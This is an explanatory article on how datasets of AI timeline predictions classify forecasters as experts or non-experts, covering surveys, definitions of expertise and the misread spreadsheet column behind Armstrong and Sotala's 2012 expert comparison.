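# Classifying forecasters as experts or non-experts in datasets of AI predictions

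## What is an AI prediction dataset, and why are its forecasters sorted?

An AI prediction dataset is a table of forecasts about artificial intelligence in which each row links a claim to a forecaster and the date of the forecast. One often-used table includes a 2007 prediction by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI forecasting, that AI would arrive in 2207. The table also separates experts from non-experts. Armstrong was one of the two people who analysed the data, and in *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released the table, he confirmed that he had classified his own forecast as a non-expert one and said he no longer stood by the date.

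"AI" in that row means human-level AI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many sources call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their definitions vary.

A reader can check Armstrong's name, the year he spoke and the year he predicted against his original statement, but not the "non-expert" entry. Nobody can observe expertise directly, so the person who compiles the table has to infer it from something visible, such as the forecaster's employer, field of work, publications or reputation. An observable trait used to infer expertise is called a proxy. The category the compiler assigns to the forecaster, whether expert, non-expert or something finer, is called a label. Errors in the label carry over into every comparison between the groups.

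### Where the forecasts come from

The simplest way to fill such a table is to gather predictions that people have chosen to make public. The result is called a statement collection. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, "of varying levels of quality".

Armstrong's row comes from a collection of statements that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kaj Sotala then categorised the statements, assigning forecasters to groups after they had made their predictions. AI Impacts later revised the table and recoded the forecasters as AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists or "other". Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes sorting them "as best we could", based on each person's apparent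 research areas and activities.

Coders have to interpret the dates too. Armstrong took the midpoint whenever a forecaster gave a range. AI Impacts pointed out that forecasts of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might then be recorded 50 years apart.

Some collections of AI predictions don't label forecasters as experts or non-experts. One example is the yearly round-up that the user jessicata publishes on the discussion forum LessWrong. jessicata calls the 2025 edition a "convenience sample", meaning that it contains predictions that were easy to find. It lists them by target year, from 2026 to 2050. The forecasters include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the film director Paul Schrader, and the owner of a pseudonymous account who claims to work in the AI industry. One commenter began to sort the forecasters, and wondered whether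 older people with a "research profile" expect AI to improve later than others do.

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which it draws those it invites, and choosing that list also determines whether respondents are labeled experts or non-experts. AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 round, it collected the names of authors who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for machine learning research (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. The survey used publication at one of the six venues as its proxy for expertise, and everyone on the list had met that condition before being asked any questions.

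A list can still include the wrong people. The organisers carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. They sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business news site. They then removed the people they had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580 respondents.

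Forecasting panels and tournaments also choose their participants beforehand, so each participant has a label on arrival. Unlike in one-off surveys, their organisers ask for forecasts precise enough to score, often from the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy submit forecasts every month. Organisers often recruit other groups for comparison, including members of the public and superforecasters, who are people who scored highly for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

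Analysts can regroup forecasters after collecting their answers. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 27 AI industry specialists, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The results combine the industry and policy specialists into one group of 52 "AI experts". The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had few AI specialists, so the "all experts" figures in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* include people who specialise in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

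Anyone can take part in open forecasting platforms without showing expertise in AI. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) takes its dates from two of these platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, and attributes the medians only to "forecasters".

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a tracker by the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects public statements from forecasters selected in advance. It charts 15 sets of forecasts from between 2023 and April 2026. To qualify, a forecaster needed at least two precise published forecasts with confidence intervals, and a definition of AGI close to the tracker's, namely that most purely cognitive labour can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. The author admits that for some forecasters the match is "a bit of a stretch", and prefers this group to more famous names in AI because "I think they have the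 best track records". This personal judgement serves the purpose of an expert column in other datasets, since it excludes people without the right reputation from the table. The chart's caption refers to "top researchers", although two of the 15 entries, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, are not individuals.

The way predictions are collected can shift the dates in a dataset, however its forecasters are labeled. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from roughly similar groups of people and concluded that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. But one survey's dates were two years earlier than those in the comparable statements, another's were 23 years later, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts had expected surveys to give later dates because people who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say or a strong agenda.

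The same effect may help explain why two recent reviews of past forecasts reached opposite conclusions. Looking back at public predictions about 2025, jessicata found that most had overestimated AI, and noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are the ones who expect striking progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at an 18-month period and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Much of his evidence comes from people who answered questions set by someone else. The two reviews also covered different questions. Several of the failed public predictions concerned AGI or AI smarter than any human, whereas Todd dealt largely with benchmark scores and company revenue. A compiler who takes the "experts" from a survey and the "non-experts" from social media would therefore find a gap between them even if the two groups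 believed the same things.

### What readers do with the label

Many readers want to know whose dates deserve more weight. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) criticized nearly every survey then available because of who had answered it. The respondents were mostly not AI scientists, or were researchers and enthusiasts devoted to human-level AI, or had been included without an objective criterion, for example because they had attended a particular conference. The only exception was Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of the 100 most cited living AI scientists. Its median respondent saw a 50% chance that by 2050 machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

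*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, takes a more inclusive approach. It compares five groups, two under the heading "AI experts" and three under "expert forecasters". The last group, Samotsvety, is a team of especially successful superforecasters who have engaged closely with AI.

| Group | Heading in the review | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Definition of AGI |
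|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | AI experts | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| Published AI researchers | AI experts | 2023 | About 2032 | AI does all tasks better than humans |
| Metaculus forecasters | Expert forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Four conditions, including robotic manipulation |
| XPT superforecasters | Expert forecasters | 2022 | 2047 | Same as Metaculus |
| Samotsvety | Expert forecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Same as Metaculus |

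All the groups in this table are experts. The review describes what kind of expertise each group has, along with its strengths and weaknesses. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else but have an incentive to hype them, while superforecasters are skilled at near-term forecasting but know less about AI. The review gives some weight to every group and concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future.

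The two headings explain little of the spread. The "expert forecasters" alone range from 2027 to 2047, almost the full range of the table. Part of that range reflects when the forecasts were made. The XPT superforecasters answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and Samotsvety's own estimate moved considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours notes in the text of the review that by February 2026 the Metaculus date for a 25% chance had moved later, from 2027 to 2029. The researchers' median year for a 50% chance moved earlier, from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in the next round, as Portfolio reported. Attributing the differences in the table to expertise requires first accounting for the dates of the forecasts and the mismatched definitions.

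The label also matters to an argument for caution in the same review. 80,000 Hours argues that if 30% of experts say an aeroplane is going to explode and 70% say it will not, the sensible response is to act as though the risk were serious. This argument depends on the forecasters being experts, because the same warning from 30% of the passengers would be worrying but much weaker evidence about the plane.

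Other people use the label to test whether experts know more. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public with what happened afterwards, and scored his own as well. Such a test only works if the compiler assigns the labels without regard to the forecasts being tested. If a compiler calls people experts because their earlier predictions came true, and then counts those same predictions in the test, the experts will score better even if expertise makes no difference. A table like FutureSearch's, which only includes people with a good reputation for past forecasts, therefore could not show that experts had forecast better in the past. It could only help test forecasts that were still unresolved when the author chose the names.

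The most common use of the label is to report what "experts" think, and these reports have a large audience. The first AI Impacts survey was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When the 2023 results appeared in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. "People are interested in what AI researchers think about these things," Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

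The description of the respondents tends to change as a study is reported. The study has "AI authors" in its title. The business news site PYMNTS covered it under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* and said it showed how the people who build AI systems think. AI authors, AI experts and people who build AI systems are three different groups, even if many people belong to all three.

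Sometimes forecasters are labelled experts only when their predictions are published. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, several staff at leading AI laboratories voiced similar fears. The news outlet Zeteo gathered their statements in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), whose full headline presents them as warnings from nine "AI Experts". This small collection uses a person's employer as a proxy for expertise. The editors chose the statements for their predictions, so the list cannot show how common such views are among laboratory staff.

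Reports for policymakers also use the word "expert" loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, opens by saying that "expert forecasts" for AGI have moved from mid-century towards the near term. Its evidence includes prediction markets and models based on computing power, with central estimates in the 2030s, and a large survey of researchers, with a median of 2047. Only the survey's participants had been checked for any sign of expertise in AI.

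## Who counts as an expert, and who as a non-expert?

Dictionaries define "expert" in different ways. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* quotes one definition based on skill and information in a special field, and another based on wide recognition as a reliable source. Psychologists who study skill often use a third, based on measured performance at a task. Chess grandmasters are experts in all three senses, because they know chess, hold a title and win games. Someone who makes predictions about AI may be an expert in only one sense, and a compiler who labels that person an "expert" in a dataset could mean any of the three.

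### Knowledge, recognition and performance

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival experts, defines experts by their knowledge. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial body of truths about the domain, because knowing slightly more than an ignorant majority is not enough, though Goldman concedes that this threshold is very vague. Finally, the expert must be able to apply this knowledge to new questions. People can have a reputation for expertise without meeting any of these conditions.

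Goldman (2016) considers a correction in a note to a later paper, *Expertise*. People who have never heard of a subject hold no false beliefs about it, so perhaps experts only need a comparatively high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. This matters for forecasters because someone who has published forty AI forecasts has probably been wrong more often than someone who has published none.

The definition is hard to apply to AI timelines because it depends on which beliefs are true. Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from secondary questions about the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Suppose two people have read everything on when human-level AI will arrive, and one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2080. At least one of them is badly wrong, and so isn't an expert on the date in the strong sense. But Goldman allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who thoroughly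 knows the evidence and the competing views. For now, a compiler can only establish this weaker kind of expertise about when human-level AI will arrive.

*Expertise* also proposes defining experts by their ability to help other people, especially laypeople, answer difficult questions or carry out difficult tasks. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* rejects this definition because some experts cannot teach and some good teachers are not experts. This objection applies to statement collections because people who explain AI well in public are likely to leave more quotable predictions, and a compiler could mistake their clarity for knowledge of the field.

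Recognition comes from other people, through a degree, an academic post, a fellowship or the respect of colleagues. Goldman treats it as evidence of expertise because the people who award credentials judge whether a trainee has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The value of that evidence depends on whether those people judged independently.

Suppose a researcher labels 80% of experts and 20% of non-experts as experts. The label then multiplies the odds that someone is an expert by four (0.8 / 0.2). If a colleague repeats the label 90% of the time, whether or not it is correct, the colleague's agreement adds no evidence, because (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9) is still four. If the colleague instead investigates, and agrees 90% of the time when the label is correct but only 45% of the time when it is wrong, the factor rises to eight. Goldman worked out the general result using the example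 of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A forecaster's fame may likewise rest on a few early judgements that everyone else repeated.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, define expertise as a person's objective level of performance in a domain. Researchers can measure a chess player's expertise by setting up positions and asking for the best move, but many professions have no such answer key. Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, judge whether someone is an expert by two criteria that don't require correct answers. Experts should discriminate, responding differently to different cases, and they should be consistent, responding the same way when a case is repeated. Consistency varies widely between professions. When weather forecasters saw the same information on different occasions,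 their predictions had a correlation of 0.98, whereas the figure for stockbrokers was only about 0.40.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two criteria in a ratio:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

The index can use different measures of each quantity, and variances are a natural choice. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for three AI milestones and answers the same questions a month later, with no relevant news in between. The first answers are 18%, 48% and 78%, and the second are 22%, 52% and 82%. The averages for the three milestones are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 900. The two answers to each question have a variance of 8, so the index is 900/8, or 112.5. Another forecaster's answers change just as much over the month, but their averages are 45, 50 and 55. This forecaster scores about 3 because they hardly distinguished between the milestones.

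The first forecaster would still score 112.5 if the least likely milestone happened and the most likely one did not. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn of a similar danger in judging people by how they reason, giving the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and perhaps eloquently. A high score shows only that the forecaster has a stable opinion. A low score is more useful to someone compiling a dataset, because a forecaster whose answers change at random cannot be reliably accurate.

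### Which forecasting tasks allow skill to develop

Whether anyone can become good at a task depends partly on the task. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared the work of decision researchers and cognitive scientists, who had reached different conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied people in fields where the subject matter stays the same, such as physics. Shanteau argued that this difference appeared to explain the disagreement, and that earlier research had paid too little attention to the task.

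Prompt, accurate feedback on their judgements is especially important in helping people improve. Larrick and Feiler explain that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Chess players, for example, learn the result of every game. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and note that strong players need a decade of serious play to learn them.

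Short-range AI questions offer some of this feedback. Someone who predicts the best score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) can check the answer six months later and try again. Members of LEAP's monthly panel could build a respectable record within a few years. They would still have far less practice than a chess master, and their task changes as companies adopt new methods and researchers replace old benchmarks. People can therefore become skilled at short-range AI forecasting, but a compiler shouldn't assume that a few years of working in the field produce that skill.

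Even when forecasters get plenty of feedback, their accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer. Weather forecasts are quite accurate a day or two ahead but not eight days ahead.

Forecasters get almost no feedback on long-range AI questions. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent a survey to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asking when superintelligence would arrive. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reports that none of the 80 who replied chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Nobody could confirm until March 2026 that they had been right about the first decade, and because all 80 had ruled it out, the result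 did not show which of them was the better forecaster.

Laypeople can check astronomers' expertise more easily than that of AI forecasters. Goldman gives the example of a claim that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to tell. Laypeople can already judge whether to trust astronomers about 2130 by checking how astronomers' earlier predictions turned out. They can't test forecasters of human-level AI on earlier arrivals, because there haven't been any. A forecaster could split the question into parts that resolve sooner, such as growth in computing power or company revenue, and earn a record on those, but that record wouldn't test the step from those parts to a date for human-level AI.

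### Expert in what?

Hambrick and colleagues point out that some car mechanics specialise in diesel engines, others in transmissions and others in body repair. People who work on AI also specialise. An engineer who trains models may know why a training run failed, but forecasting a benchmark score requires knowing how quickly scores have risen before, how hard the remaining problems are and which systems companies will release before the deadline. Forecasting wages requires knowledge of labour economics. Walsh observes that the number of jobs depends on productivity growth, new occupations, globalisation and retirement as well as on what machines can do.

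The main part of Walsh's survey, from January and February 2017, shows how hard it can be to say who the experts on a question are. Respondents marked which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The occupations came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in which a small group of economists and machine learning researchers had labelled them at a workshop in Oxford.

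The workshop classified 37 of the 70 occupations as at risk. In Walsh's survey, the median number classified as at risk was 33 among the 200 AI researchers, 29 among the 101 robotics researchers and 37 among the 473 non-experts. The non-experts' median matched the workshop's total, although they may have chosen different occupations. Walsh notes that no definitive list of occupations at risk exists, so nobody could check which group was right. He gave respondents links to descriptions of the work in each occupation. AI researchers may well have needed them, since someone can understand robots without knowing what a job involves.

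Expertise is therefore relative to a question, and an "expert" label that doesn't specify the question is incomplete.

### Six forecasters

The six people in this table are hypothetical, but someone like each of them could appear in an AI prediction dataset.

| Forecaster | Knowledge | Recognition by a profession | Performance at forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a leading AI laboratory who has never published | Current systems and how to build them | Mostly inside the company | Unknown |
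| Researcher in medical imaging | One application of AI, in depth | Publications and an academic post | Unknown |
| Growth economist | Productivity, growth and wages | Strong, in economics | Unknown for AI |
| Chief executive of an AI laboratory | Unreleased systems and company plans | Fame, and perhaps a scientific reputation | Depends on how precise past statements were |
| Independent theorist of general AI | The arguments about human-level AI | Limited to a small community | Unknown |
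| Forecaster with a strong record | Varies | Mostly among other forecasters | Good on past questions |

An engineer with no publications may know more than anyone else in the dataset about what next year's models will be able to do, but a compiler who looks only at publications would classify the engineer as a non-expert. Classifying people by employer could cause the opposite mistake. Someone who has spent three years working on one part of an AI laboratory's data storage would count as an expert, but may know little about what the models can do.

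A medical-imaging researcher is clearly an expert on when AI will read scans as well as radiologists do, but it is debatable whether they are also an expert on when human-level AI will arrive. Walsh gives interpreting mammograms as an example of the specialised tasks that much AI research addresses, in contrast to general intelligence. A sceptic could say that this researcher is just a well-informed outsider on the general question. Another view is that someone who trains neural networks knows where they fail, and that this knowledge bears on how soon AI could match people at most jobs. Both positions are reasonable, and the inclusion of such researchers in lists of AI conference authors doesn't show which is right.

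An economist may be an expert on how AI will affect wages but is probably not an expert on benchmark scores. A dataset that contains both kinds of forecast needs a label for each forecast, because one label per person would be misleading on some questions.

The chief executive is more famous than the other five and has the clearest interest in what people believe about AI. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), track records, and interests and biases. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies with drug company sponsors. Many of the company-sponsored researchers were presumably competent. Similarly, the executive may be an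 expert on any definition and still give a forecast that deserves less weight because of that interest.

Of the six, the independent theorist may have spent the most time on the question of when human-level AI will arrive. In Goldman's weaker sense, the theorist is an expert on that question. But people who expect general AI soon have more reason to devote their careers to it, as Walsh suspected when he looked at Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. The largest group among its 170 respondents was 72 participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence. About 64% of the conference participants replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and those who replied typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

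Goldman considers a strong track record perhaps the best evidence of expertise available to a layperson. A forecaster's record is evidence of expertise on the kinds of question where the forecaster earned it. Success at predicting elections or wars shows care with probabilities and evidence, which should help with AI questions too, but it doesn't show any knowledge of AI.

### Who ends up among the non-experts

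Compilers usually define experts and count everyone else as non-experts. The non-experts can therefore include technology journalists, futurists, physicists, members of the public and superforecasters, whose only common feature is that they lack the trait the compiler looked for. Some organisers count one or more of these groups as experts instead, as 80,000 Hours does with superforecasters.

Walsh found his non-experts through The Conversation, a website that publishes news and commentary from universities. An article there about Libratus, a program that had just beaten top poker players, ended by inviting readers to take the survey, which received 548 responses. Walsh thought it "reasonable to suppose" that most respondents were not experts in AI or robotics, but he does not report checking. He describes the website's readers as educated and fairly affluent, with 85% having at least an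 undergraduate degree and 40% reporting an income of $100,000 or more. The respondents may have been even more unusual, since they had chosen to read an article about AI and then volunteered for a survey about it.

LEAP's organisers, by contrast, pay the members of the public who answer their questions, which gives people a reason to take part even if they have no interest in AI. A paid sample can have other problems, such as respondents who rush through the questions, but it is closer to what most readers mean by "the public" than a group recruited through an article on AI. Walsh nevertheless concluded from his survey that automation may leave society more time to prepare "than the public fear". His data support a narrower conclusion about readers of a university news site who were interested in AI.

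The last question in Walsh's survey repeated one from Müller and Bostrom's. It asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. These are the median answers from both surveys:

| Group | Label in its survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–2013 | Experts | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
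| Walsh's AI researchers, 2017 | Experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh's robotics researchers, 2017 | Experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh's readers of The Conversation, 2017 | Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Müller and Bostrom's experts, surveyed earlier, gave a date for a 50% chance of AI that matches humans that was one year away from the date Walsh's non-experts gave and more than 20 years away from the date his experts gave. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents were conference participants, who may have shared an interest in such AI with the people who clicked on the poker article. If so, part of the gap that Walsh attributed to expertise could reflect differences in interest. The comparison can't prove this, because the surveys were about four years apart and Müller and Bostrom's respondents also included leading AI researchers.

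The mix of people among the non-experts can even reverse a comparison with experts. Suppose the experts in a dataset expect human-level AI in 2050 on average, AI enthusiasts expect it in 2035, and superforecasters expect it in 2060. If the non-experts are 80 enthusiasts and 20 superforecasters, their average is 2040, ten years earlier than the experts' average. If they are 20 enthusiasts and 80 superforecasters, their average is 2055, five years later than the experts'. Experts would appear to expect human-level AI later than other people in the first case and earlier in the second, even though the enthusiasts and superforecasters gave the same answers in both.

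Compilers can avoid this problem by reporting each kind of non-expert separately. If they have too few people for that, they should at least say who the non-experts are and how they found them.

### Wrong labels and different definitions

Suppose someone with a paper at one of the AI conferences that Walsh used had read the poker article and filled in the survey at the end of it. Walsh would have counted them as a non-expert, even though they met his own condition for being an expert. This would be misclassification, a difference between a person's label and their true status. A person's true status is the category they would get if someone applied a stated definition with full information. Compilers can correct such mistakes when further information reveals them, as the organisers of the latest AI Impacts survey did when they removed the respondents they had invited by mistake.

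Whether the medical-imaging researcher counts as an expert on human-level AI depends on how a dataset's compiler defines "expert". One compiler may define experts as people who publish at leading AI conferences, and another as people who work on general AI. The two could agree on every fact about the researcher and still choose different labels without either making a mistake. They can only resolve the disagreement by arguing about which definition suits the question.

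Vague definitions make it hard to tell whether a label is wrong. Walsh drew part of his AI group from people who had published at a conference in 2011, and surveyed them in 2017. Anyone who had left the field by then would count as an expert if the definition were "has published at a leading AI conference", but not if it were "currently does AI research". Similarly, whether a doctoral student with a single paper counts depends on how many papers the definition requires. Nobody can count the wrong labels in the dataset unless the compiler has written down a definition, including the question and the date to which it applies.

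## What went wrong when the MIRI dataset was split in two?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, defined what counts as an expert but appear to have used the wrong labels in their published comparison of experts and non-experts. They wanted to know whether the two groups predict different dates for human-level AI. They defined experts as people with expertise in relevant fields, such as AI research or software development, and non-experts as journalists, writers and amateurs. The definition is broad, since a programmer who had never worked on AI would qualify, but it is clear enough to classify most forecasters.

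### The 2012 comparison

The data came from the collection of statements that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had commissioned. It contained 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards. Many gave no date for human-level AI. Some were philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Armstrong could read 95 of the predictions as giving a date, and he reduced each to a single year. Of these, 62 counted as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

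Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years away each prediction placed human-level AI, and graphed the results separately for experts and non-experts. The two graphs were almost identical. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) fell 16 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that both groups might be using similar psychological procedures, and concluded that nothing in the data indicated that experts added any value.

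The result fitted an argument from earlier in the same paper. Armstrong and Sotala had used Shanteau's work on which tasks experts do well to argue that predicting when AI will arrive has nearly all the features of a task experts do badly, above all the lack of feedback. Readers who accepted this argument had little reason to suspect a mistake in the data.

Even with correct labels, the comparison would have been weak evidence that the groups were alike. Armstrong had published early results in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), where one commenter was confident that a formal statistical test would find no difference between experts and amateurs. Armstrong agreed, and said he hadn't run one because with so little data it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

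Experts and non-experts could have had quite different prediction habits without the difference showing up in this sample. The shares predicting AI in 16 to 25 years differed by about five percentage points. By a rough calculation that treats all 95 predictions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 15 points more among experts to 26 points more among non-experts.

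In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim with a different statistic. They left out predictions beyond 2100 and reported a standard deviation of 26 years for the experts' dates and 27 years for the non-experts'. But a standard deviation measures only how spread out the dates are. Forecasts of 2020, 2040 and 2060 have the same standard deviation as forecasts of 2050, 2070 and 2090, although the second set is 30 years later.

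Leaving out the latest dates could also have hidden a difference. The 2012 paper counted seven predictions beyond 2100, three of them from experts, so the cut removed 5% of the expert predictions and 12% of the non-expert ones. Armstrong had noticed in his blog post that amateurs were relatively more likely to predict AI more than 75 years ahead. The excluded forecasts came from that part of the range, where he had seen the groups differ.

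### A column for something else

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published in May 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that the comparison was based on a misread spreadsheet column. She reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The spreadsheet had eight columns recording how each forecaster reached a prediction. One was for causal models, which predict an outcome from its underlying causes, and another was for non-causal models, which extend a trend such as the growth in computing power. Others covered comparisons with similar cases, philosophical arguments, restatements of earlier predictions and unclear methods. The last two were "expert authority" and "non-expert authority".

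Grace inferred the meaning of "expert authority" from comments and context. It seemed to cover experts who gave their own intuition without further justification and non-experts who based their opinion on what experts thought. The column therefore described the support for a prediction, so a journalist's prediction could be marked "expert authority" if it quoted a scientist.

The public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Its "expert authority" column had 62 predictions marked and 33 unmarked, which exactly matches the group sizes in the paper. Sotala, who had categorised the predictions, suggested that someone must have read this column as the expert label. He seems to have inferred this rather than remembered it, and the matching counts could in principle be a coincidence. But if Armstrong and Sotala did use the "expert authority" column, that would also explain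 why the spreadsheet has no separate column for experts.

Sotala sorted the predictions by method, while Armstrong estimated the dates and wrote up the early results. One of them may have misunderstood the column when using the other's work. This would have been an easy mistake, because the 2012 paper discusses "expert authority" as a method of prediction in one section and the status of forecasters in another.

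Armstrong counted his own 2007 forecast as non-expert, but this doesn't help settle the question, because either column could have led to that label. The forecast would be non-expert under a true expert column if Sotala had considered Armstrong an outsider at the time, and under the "expert authority" column if Sotala had recorded some other method.

Grace found five people who appeared in both groups: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician I. J. Good. Each had made several predictions, only some of which were marked "expert authority". A column describing people should rarely change from one statement to the next, although a person can gain or lose expertise over a career. These repeated entries made up a little over 10% of the data, so they could explain only part of the similarity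 between the two groups.

Other people were listed only in the wrong group. Grace asked whether each person had ever worked in artificial intelligence, and named five doubtful cases. The table also shows whether those five meet the definition in the 2012 paper.

| Person | Known as | Side of the split | Under the paper's own definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | AGI researcher | Non-expert | Expert |
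| Marcus Hutter | AI theorist | Non-expert | Expert |
| Kevin Warwick | Cybernetics and robotics researcher | Non-expert | Expert |
| Brad Darrach | Journalist | Expert | Non-expert |
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher who writes about AI | Expert | Debatable |

Bostrom's classification depends on how broadly "relevant fields" is interpreted, so his entry could reflect a dispute over the definition. The other four are misclassified on any reasonable reading. Darrach wrote a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, an early robot. If he was reporting what researchers had told him, "expert authority" fairly described his method, and the error came when someone took the label to mean that Darrach himself was an expert.

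Grace had not checked everyone's background. She counted about ten of the 95 entries as obviously dubious and another 30 as dubious for other reasons. She thought the column was fairly closely related to true expertise, but not closely enough to learn much about experts from the result.

Crossing the two kinds of information shows what Armstrong and Sotala had compared:

| Forecaster | Prediction rests on expert judgement alone | Prediction rests on a model, an argument or something else |
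|---|---|---|
| Expert | Counted as expert | Counted as non-expert |
| Non-expert | Counted as expert | Counted as non-expert |

The graphs compared the columns, although the paper's conclusion was about the difference between the rows. With some experts and some non-experts in both columns, the graphs would have looked similar even if experts and non-experts gave rather different dates.

Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally found that predictions resting on expert authority look much like other predictions. Grace thought this sounded interesting but was probably unsurprising, because it is fairly random whether people give reasons on a particular occasion. Kurzweil's predicted date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions trends in computer hardware when he states it.

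Grace was able to find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Armstrong had invited readers to use it to make their own estimates of the dates, though not of the labels. When a reader asked how she had noticed the error, Grace did not remember well. She thought she had probably wanted to rerun the comparison without some of the entries, and had looked for the expert column and not found one.

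AI Impacts knew of a problem well before it published the correction. Its page *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, last updated in June 2015, already describes the finding as in doubt because of errors in the analysis. Grace explained that they had held back the correction, hoping to repeat the analysis with people classified properly. They did not find the time, and she published the correction anyway so that nobody would rely on the finding. Instead of a new two-way comparison, she offered a graph of four groups that AI Impacts had already made from the same collection.

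### Four groups instead of two

The four-group graph came from an edited version of the data. AI Impacts had removed duplicate entries and any prediction made within ten years of another by the same person. It also removed summary results from large surveys, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, and some entries that appeared to have been collected in a biased way. After a few additions, the dataset had 65 predictions, down from 95. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

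AI Impacts also interpreted the dates differently, recording the earliest year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. If someone who expected human-level AI by 2020 was asked whether it would exist by 2060 and said yes, the entry would be 2060. The recorded dates are therefore upper limits on the dates people expected, and partly reflect the questions they were asked.

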